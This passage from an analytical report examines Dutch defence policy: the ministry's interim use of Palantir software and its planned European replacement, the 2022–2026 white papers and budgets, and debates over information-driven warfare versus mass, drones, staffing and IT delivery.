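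On the second track, the forces keep using Palantir until then, because the ministry considers the software crucial at both the tactical and the strategic level. There are three safeguards:

- Only Palantir employees who have Dutch nationality and the required security clearance may enter the network.
- The data stay under full Dutch control in the ministry's own private cloud, and none move to a data centre outside the Netherlands.
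- Palantir staff take no part in operations or exercises, and can see only metadata: the data catalogue, records of where data came from and how they were processed, and usage statistics.

These measures deal well with the fear that prompted the letter, that a foreign company could read Dutch secrets. However, a catalogue and usage statistics can still show an outsider what the forces collect and what interests them. The measures also do nothing about a supplier that stops delivering, or about bad advice.

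The financing was not entirely clear either. The official told Boswijk in the decision note that the 2026 white paper included the investment for the European system. Boswijk wrote in his letter that the ministry was still working out how much it needed and would fit the amount into the defence budget. Both statements can be true if the white paper reserved room in the budget without setting a final amount, but the letter did not give parliament a figure.

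It is also unclear which Palantir products the forces use. Boswijk named the company in his letter but no product. Kathmann and Bolhuis (2026), in *De afhankelijkheid van Palantir bij Defensie*, asked about Gotham and Foundry, two of its best-known products. *Motie van het lid Dassen* (2026), tabled on 2 July by the leader of the pro-European party Volt, states that the ministry also uses Palantir within NATO, where the Maven Smart System lets weapon systems from different countries work together. In October, Dassen (2026), in *Het FTM-artikel 'Palantir heeft ‘gevaarlijke’ grip op cruciale Europese infrastructuur'*, asked whether the ministry had long been running a pilot with a view to buying Maven, and if so why it had not told the House.

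### Is a capable foreign system worth the dependence?

The ministry's case for using Palantir now is strong if one accepts its view of the threat. Boswijk argued that the software gives the forces a clear advantage over potential opponents, and a European system that may work in 2028 would not help in a crisis in 2027. Some government and military officials say Europe has no exact equivalent with the same scale and operational experience, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. Allies that use the same software can also share a picture of the battlefield more easily.

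Ministers argue that the dependence is manageable. Brekelmans told the Tweede Kamer committee that defence contracts always leave room to change supplier, and that the ministry keeps enough expertise to run systems itself. Tuinman said that the ministry owns the data, the analyses and the servers. He called Palantir an "open standard", meaning that the ministry can inspect the software and keep using it even if the company or the United States cuts off updates.

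That last claim is the weakest part of the case. An open standard is normally a published format for exchanging data, which makes data easier to move elsewhere but does not by itself give anyone access to the code. Six Dijkstra (2025) stated in *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s* that Dutch supervisory bodies have no access to the source code of the Palantir software that the police and the ministry use. The ministry may be able to see code that the supervisors can't, but then outsiders have no way to check. Tuinman also told the committee that software is out of date after three weeks and needs updating. If so, a system without updates would keep running but soon lose the advantage for which the ministry chose it.

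Critics also argue that the longer the forces use a system, the harder it becomes to leave, even if the contract allows it, because they train more staff on it and build more working methods around it. In the January debate, Belhirch of D66 asked who owned the data, whether there was an exit strategy, and how the use of Palantir fitted with Dutch ambitions on human rights. Tuinman's answer covered ownership and control but not human rights.

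The critics can also cite Germany. In May, Dassen (2026) wrote in *Motie van het lid Dassen* that the German armed forces had chosen a European alternative over Palantir. He used the argument about allies against Palantir, saying that European forces would work together better if they shared a European system. Siebold, Loeve and colleagues (2026) reported in *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* that by November defence ministries across Europe were looking for ways to limit their dependence on the company.

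In 2020 the Dutch Ministry of Defence had already written that the country could not own everything and had to weigh where it wanted more independence and where it was willing to accept the risk of depending on others. It also thought that protection at the European level might make national ownership unnecessary. The two-track policy follows that reasoning. It is a sensible compromise as long as the second track really is temporary, which makes the date important.

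The ministry and its critics are closer on timing than they sound. Dassen's July motion asked the government to end all use of Palantir within two years, by which time the ministry expects to have only the basis of a replacement. Jagtenberg and Struijs (2026), in *Motie van het lid Jagtenberg c.s. over een concrete tijdlijn*, asked in October for a concrete timeline, with an alternative available within two years at the latest. That month Boswijk expected to have a European alternative before the end of 2028, according to Monterie (2026), in *Nederlandse leger vervangt over twee jaar Palantir*. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands aims to replace Palantir with sovereign military AI system by 2028* (2026) described the mid-2028 target more cautiously, as a system that could eventually replace key Palantir functions. A working basis, an available alternative and a complete replacement are different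 milestones, and years could pass between the first and the last.

Replacing Palantir would not end the wider dependence on American suppliers. In November, Jagtenberg and Boujdaini (2026) asked in *Het artikel ‘Na Palantir gaat Defensie opnieuw in zee’* where the ministry uses software and other products from Anduril, another American company, and whether it plans to use more of them.

A few tests would do much to settle this dispute. In an exercise, the ministry could cut Palantir off, block all updates for some months and see how much still worked. It could have staff solve the same tasks with Palantir and with the best European system. Independent experts could audit the code, and a confidential committee of MPs could read the contract's exit clauses. Boswijk mentioned no such results in his letter, and the public may not even learn how widely the forces use the software. In 2025, Tuinman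 refused to say which parts of the ministry used it, in order to protect military capabilities (Van Houwelingen and Tuinman, *Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen (FvD) aan de Minister van Defensie*, 2025). That is a fair reason to withhold a list of units, but it doesn't explain why parliament could not see, in confidence, whether the forces can manage without the supplier.

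## How the white papers of 2022 to 2026 used the vision

The government formed after the 2021 elections was the first that could turn the vision into units and budgets. On 11 February 2022, two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Ministerie van Defensie announced an extra €3 billion a year for defence. The ministry's white paper after the invasion, *Sterker Nederland, veiliger Europa* (2022), put the figure at €5 billion.

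Minister Kajsa Ollongren and State Secretary Christophe van der Maat wrote there that the forces were becoming smarter, more technologically advanced and more adaptable, "acting on the basis of the best information". This is almost the vision's wording, with faster reactions and better combat power added. They almost certainly took it from the vision but did not credit it.

The ministers also changed the order of priorities. They put readiness first because the security situation had worsened so much, and information-driven operations, the basis of the whole organisation in 2020, became the last of six lines of action. They still called working in an information-driven way a necessity rather than a choice. The money was for sensors, analysts, satellite communications, command software and cyber units.

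The progress letter of July 2023 moved further from the vision, which it did not mention. In it, the Ministerie van Defensie presented its policy on information-driven operations as the detailed version of the sixth line of action, paid for from the same budget. The letter's practical steps included a permanent joint headquarters, backup sites for the data centres, and courses on the new way of working at every stage of a military career.

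The Dutch Ministry of Defence published its *Defence White Paper 2024* in September 2024. The paper kept digital transformation and multi-domain operations as separate topics, but the first purchases it announced were tanks, more F-35s and extra anti-submarine frigates. In July 2025 the ministry published a separate digital strategy, the *Digitale Transformatie Strategie*, which takes the 2024 white paper as its starting point. Its introduction is headed with the motto *gevechtskracht door rekenkracht*, "combat power through computing power". The state secretary sent a separate IT portfolio strategy to the Tweede Kamer on 27 October 2025.

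The white paper of 29 June 2026, *Samen voorwaarts!* ("Forward together!"), has the same 2035 horizon as the vision, according to an official's decision note, Ministerie van Defensie's *Aanbieding Defensienota 2026* (2026). The official described a force built mainly for combat power, endurance and adaptability, whereas efficiency had previously come first, and called digitalisation, data and speed decisive. Neither this note nor the ministry's covering letter mentions the 2020 vision. Its ideas clearly survived, but later ministers cited the previous white paper as their starting point.

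### From 1.48% to 3.5% of GDP

The table sets the ministry's 2022 plans for total spending beside three of the white paper's six lines of action.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total defence spending (€ billion) | 14.8 | 15.8 | 19.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Share of GDP | 1.61% | 1.68% | 2.03% | 2.01% | 1.83% |
| Support and stocks (€ million) | 0 | 327 | 815 | 1,307 | 1,577 |
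| Specialisms, such as air and missile defence (€ million) | 0 | 521 | 957 | 1,020 | 2,107 |
| Information-driven work and operations (€ million) | 0 | 434 | 733 | 918 | 885 |

This was a steep rise from the 1.48% the ministry had expected in 2020, but under these plans the country would have dropped below NATO's 2% norm again in 2026. DutchNews.nl (2025) reported that the country only just met the norm in June 2025, when the caretaker cabinet backed the NATO secretary-general's call to spend 5% of GDP, with 3.5% for defence itself and 1.5% for related projects such as cybersecurity and infrastructure. The next coalition agreed to fix the 3.5% in law, with 2035 as the target year.

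The Dutch central bank has advised the government on how to spend the extra defence money, which in the long term comes to more than €19 billion a year, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch central bank urges targeted use of extra defence billions* (2026). This sum is not directly comparable with the vision's €13–17 billion because the two start from different budgets. In 2020 the ministry counted from a planned budget of €11.2 billion in 2035, while the €19 billion appears to come on top of a budget that had already reached about 2% of GDP. That is consistent with a rise from 2% to 3.5% of GDP, which would cost €19 billion in an economy of some €1,270 billion, a plausible size for the Netherlands in the next few years. Inflation since 2020 also makes the newer euros worth less.

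Shares of GDP allow a fairer comparison. The vision's growth paths put 2% of GDP in 2035 at about €18.2 billion, which implies an economy of some €910 billion. The most expensive path, at roughly €27 billion, would have taken about 3% of GDP. The Netherlands has now committed itself to a larger share than the full programme required.

The rise from 2% to 3.5% of GDP changes the argument over information and mass, because the 2% norm left little money for anything beyond the promises to allies. At 3.5%, a government can afford a good deal of both if it can find the people and the factories and get its networks to work.

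### Can a small force win with better information?

The Netherlands will never outnumber Russia, so it needs some other advantage. In a model of combat from the First World War by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, the strength of a force equals the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units, provided both sides aim their fire. To match an opponent twice its size, a force must therefore be four times as effective per unit.

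A better gun alone will rarely deliver a fourfold improvement. Information might, because a unit that knows where its opponent is can fire first and waste fewer shots. Staying hidden also helps, because in this model a larger side that has to fire blindly into an area loses much of the benefit of its numbers. On this view, sensors and cyber operations against enemy radar are the cheapest way for a small country to gain combat power.

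The navy's plans in the 2022 white paper depended on its ships sharing data constantly. The navy wanted to spread its sensors and weapons over crewed and uncrewed ships, helicopters and aircraft, which would make the fleet harder to destroy with submarines or hypersonic missiles. In the longer term, it expected to deliver more combat power with the same number of people or fewer.

Information received a fairly large share of the 2022 budget. The sixth line of action received just under €3 billion from 2023 to 2026, about 17% of the spending on all six lines, compared with about 12% in the vision's cost inventory, though the comparison is rough because the categories differ. But its funding peaked at around €0.9 billion a year, roughly half of the €1.5–2 billion a year that the ministry had wanted for information in 2020. Ministerie van Defensie (2025) later added money for digitalisation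 from that spring's budget decisions.

The ministry's evidence for the benefits is weaker. It argued in 2022 that people with relevant, reliable and current information decide better and faster, and that better IT makes the whole organisation more efficient. Both claims are plausible, but the ministry did not estimate how much faster commanders would decide, or how many shells or soldiers that speed could replace. Lanchester's model also assumes that units can keep firing, which the Dutch forces could not be sure of doing in 2022.

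### Numbers, stocks and endurance

The case for mass rests on the need to keep fighting after the first weeks of a war. A force that can find every target but has no ammunition left cannot strike any. It also loses people and equipment, and has to replace both for as long as its opponent does. Russia's war in Ukraine has made this argument hard to dismiss.

In its letter of February 2022, before the invasion of Ukraine, the Ministerie van Defensie had already named operational support and stocks as the two big bottlenecks. According to the white paper, exercises stalled for lack of spare parts, transport and ammunition. The Marine Corps and the Airmobile Brigade shared their Stinger anti-aircraft missiles and mortars, so they could not train with them independently or deploy at the same time. The ministry regularly had to turn down requests from allies. The invasion made these problems more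 urgent and brought an extra €2 billion a year.

Planned spending on support and stocks rose almost fivefold between 2023 and 2026, while spending on information levelled off after 2025. In its list of investments, the Ministerie van Defensie put the second phase of extra stocks at €1 billion to €2.5 billion and GrIT, the programme to renew the ministry's IT infrastructure, at €250 million to €1 billion.

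The 2024 plan to give the army its own tanks again went further, because it reversed part of the vision. In 2020 the ministry wanted more specialisation within NATO and the EU, and in 2022 the army gave the example of Germany supplying tanks and the Netherlands fire support. In *Yeşilgöz wil een compleet andere krijgsmacht*, an opinion piece for Wynia's Week, Vrijsen (2026) recalls that Hans Hillen, the minister who had scrapped the old tanks, gave his staff hobby drones as a farewell present in 2012 and told them these were the future, which baffled most of the generals.

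In the white paper of 2026, the ministry combined the two approaches in a "smart mix" of advanced systems and affordable mass, which Monocle's *Dutch seek to dronify military using lessons from Ukraine* describes as expensive, highly capable systems alongside cheap, expendable ones. In the navy, crewed command ships would direct swarms of uncrewed vessels. Within five years, unmanned systems are to deliver more than half of all "operational effects", which Rob de Wijk of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies explains as the means by which the forces engage an enemy (De Wijk (2026), in *The Ministry of Defence's memorandum is particularly vague*).

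Mass of this kind depends much more on information than shells do. Someone has to find the targets, keep the links open despite jamming and share the results. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The Netherlands' Defense White Paper* (2026), which summarises the white paper, mentions a single data cloud that would combine information from satellites, radars and drones almost in real time. The two camps therefore now largely want the same purchases. Van der Meiden's *Defensieplanning* (2026), a study by the think tank under a programme commissioned by the ministries of defence and foreign affairs, likewise treats combat power as one coherent system. The camps still disagree about how much the forces could do after an opponent had cut the links. Tanks and artillery with full ammunition stocks are a good safeguard against that loss, which is a reason to keep funding them.

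Drones bought for storage in 2026 might be worth little by 2030. Vrijsen points out that new weapons are practically out of date after a few months on the shelf, so a country at war needs the knowledge and the factories to keep updating them. The Ukrainian service reports that the Dutch plan contracts of 10 to 15 years to stabilise weapons production. Such contracts make much more sense if the ministry pays for production capacity and leaves the design open than if it orders one model.

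Critics doubt that the mix is a real choice. Vrijsen asks which crewed systems the minister will scrap to make room, and finds no answer in the white paper. He also thinks the ministry treats drones as a fashion, as if Russia would fight its next war in exactly the same way. De Wijk finds it unclear how the Dutch forces will adopt what Ukraine has learned about drones. The target is also ambiguous. According to the Ukrainian summary, unmanned systems would carry out half of operational *tasks*, which would include reconnaissance flights and supply runs and would be much easier to achieve than half of all attacks on an enemy.

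### Doubts about delivery

A third group of sceptics mainly questions whether the ministry can make what it buys work. Their best evidence is that the ministry keeps reporting the same shortages.

Staffing is the clearest case. The vision had counted on less labour-intensive forces, but in 2022 the ministry needed thousands of people on top of its existing vacancies, and in 2024 it set aside an extra €260 million a year to attract and keep staff. By 2026 it was planning for much larger growth. The Ministerie van Defensie traced a circulating figure of 122,000 people to a first estimate from mid-2025, when it was designing a wartime organisation. The Ukrainian summary gives a target of 100,000 by 2030, up from about 35,000, but the 35,000 probably leaves out civilian staff and reservists, so the real increase would be smaller.

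The Ministry of Defence has given up the idea that technology would let it manage with a smaller workforce. Early signs on recruitment are mixed. MPs have asked when the intake of professional soldiers will again reach 100% of the target. Asked about staffing, the ministry pointed to faster procedures and new medical examination sites in Wezep and Oirschot. MPs also asked what risks the ministry runs by shortening training, which is a fair question if those recruits are to operate more complex systems.

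The ministry's own statements about its IT are damaging. In February 2022 the Ministerie van Defensie called its IT outdated and said the cost was growing exponentially, as in other large organisations. It set aside €1.15 billion a year for backlogs across IT, buildings and equipment maintenance. The 2023 letter listed GrIT and FOXTROT, a programme for secure long-distance links between mainly land units, as work still under way. It also mentioned NATO's Federated Mission Network, which is meant to let allied systems connect. The ministry had described the same problems in 2020, and two more digital strategies followed in 2025. This doesn't prove failure, since large IT programmes take years and old systems keep ageing in the meantime, but new strategies are weak evidence that the systems connect.

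The Ministry of Defence's progress report of spring 2026 has a section on shortcomings identified by the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the ministries' spending and management. The report expands the account of one of them, the security of military sites. It also gives digital transformation its own chapter because of its growing effect on combat power. The ministry's 2022 white paper cites an earlier finding by the Court that bears more directly on information. The Court had concluded that the intelligence act was putting the effectiveness of the intelligence services under pressure. According to the ministry, the services could not use their powers well enough to detect threats, above all in cyberspace.

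Money does not turn into fighting power quickly, either. The ministry warned in 2022 that the readiness of some units might fall further before it rose, because ammunition and spare parts take long to deliver and some specialists are hard to recruit or take long to train. Time may now be what the armed forces lack most. According to Vrijsen, General Onno Eichelsheim, the Chief of Defence, called the years 2028–2030 extremely critical at the presentation of the 2026 white paper. The target date for unmanned systems is 2031, after those years have passed.

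Vrijsen also doubts that the ministry can act as the venture capitalist it now wants to be. He writes that it used to fund experiments generously but refused to finance series production, and paid for products only once they had been delivered without early defects. Banks would not lend to the manufacturers without a signed contract. The coalition wants to spend 10% of the defence budget on innovation and set up a special authority to scale it up. This could break the deadlock, but Vrijsen expects parliament and the accounting rules to prevent the necessary risk-taking.

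The ministry argues that it cannot do everything at once after decades of cuts. That is reasonable, but it makes clear milestones more important, and the 2026 white paper disappoints on this point. In the spring of 2026, the ministry had acknowledged that higher spending calls for clarity about goals, priorities and results, and had promised that the white paper would give direction on the choices (Ministerie van Defensie, 2026). De Wijk found only broad direction in it and no concrete plan for the next few years. Funding for the measures was to follow in the 2027 budget and still needed approval from parliament, where the cabinet had no majority.

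An MP asked how the minister would prevent extra money from piling up without operational improvement. The Ministerie van Defensie referred to the investments in the 2024 white paper, which are inputs rather than operational results. In 2022 it had promised a dashboard with clear indicators of readiness, but it planned to report progress to MPs in confidential annexes and briefings. In 2026 it would not publish how many extra F-35s it was buying.
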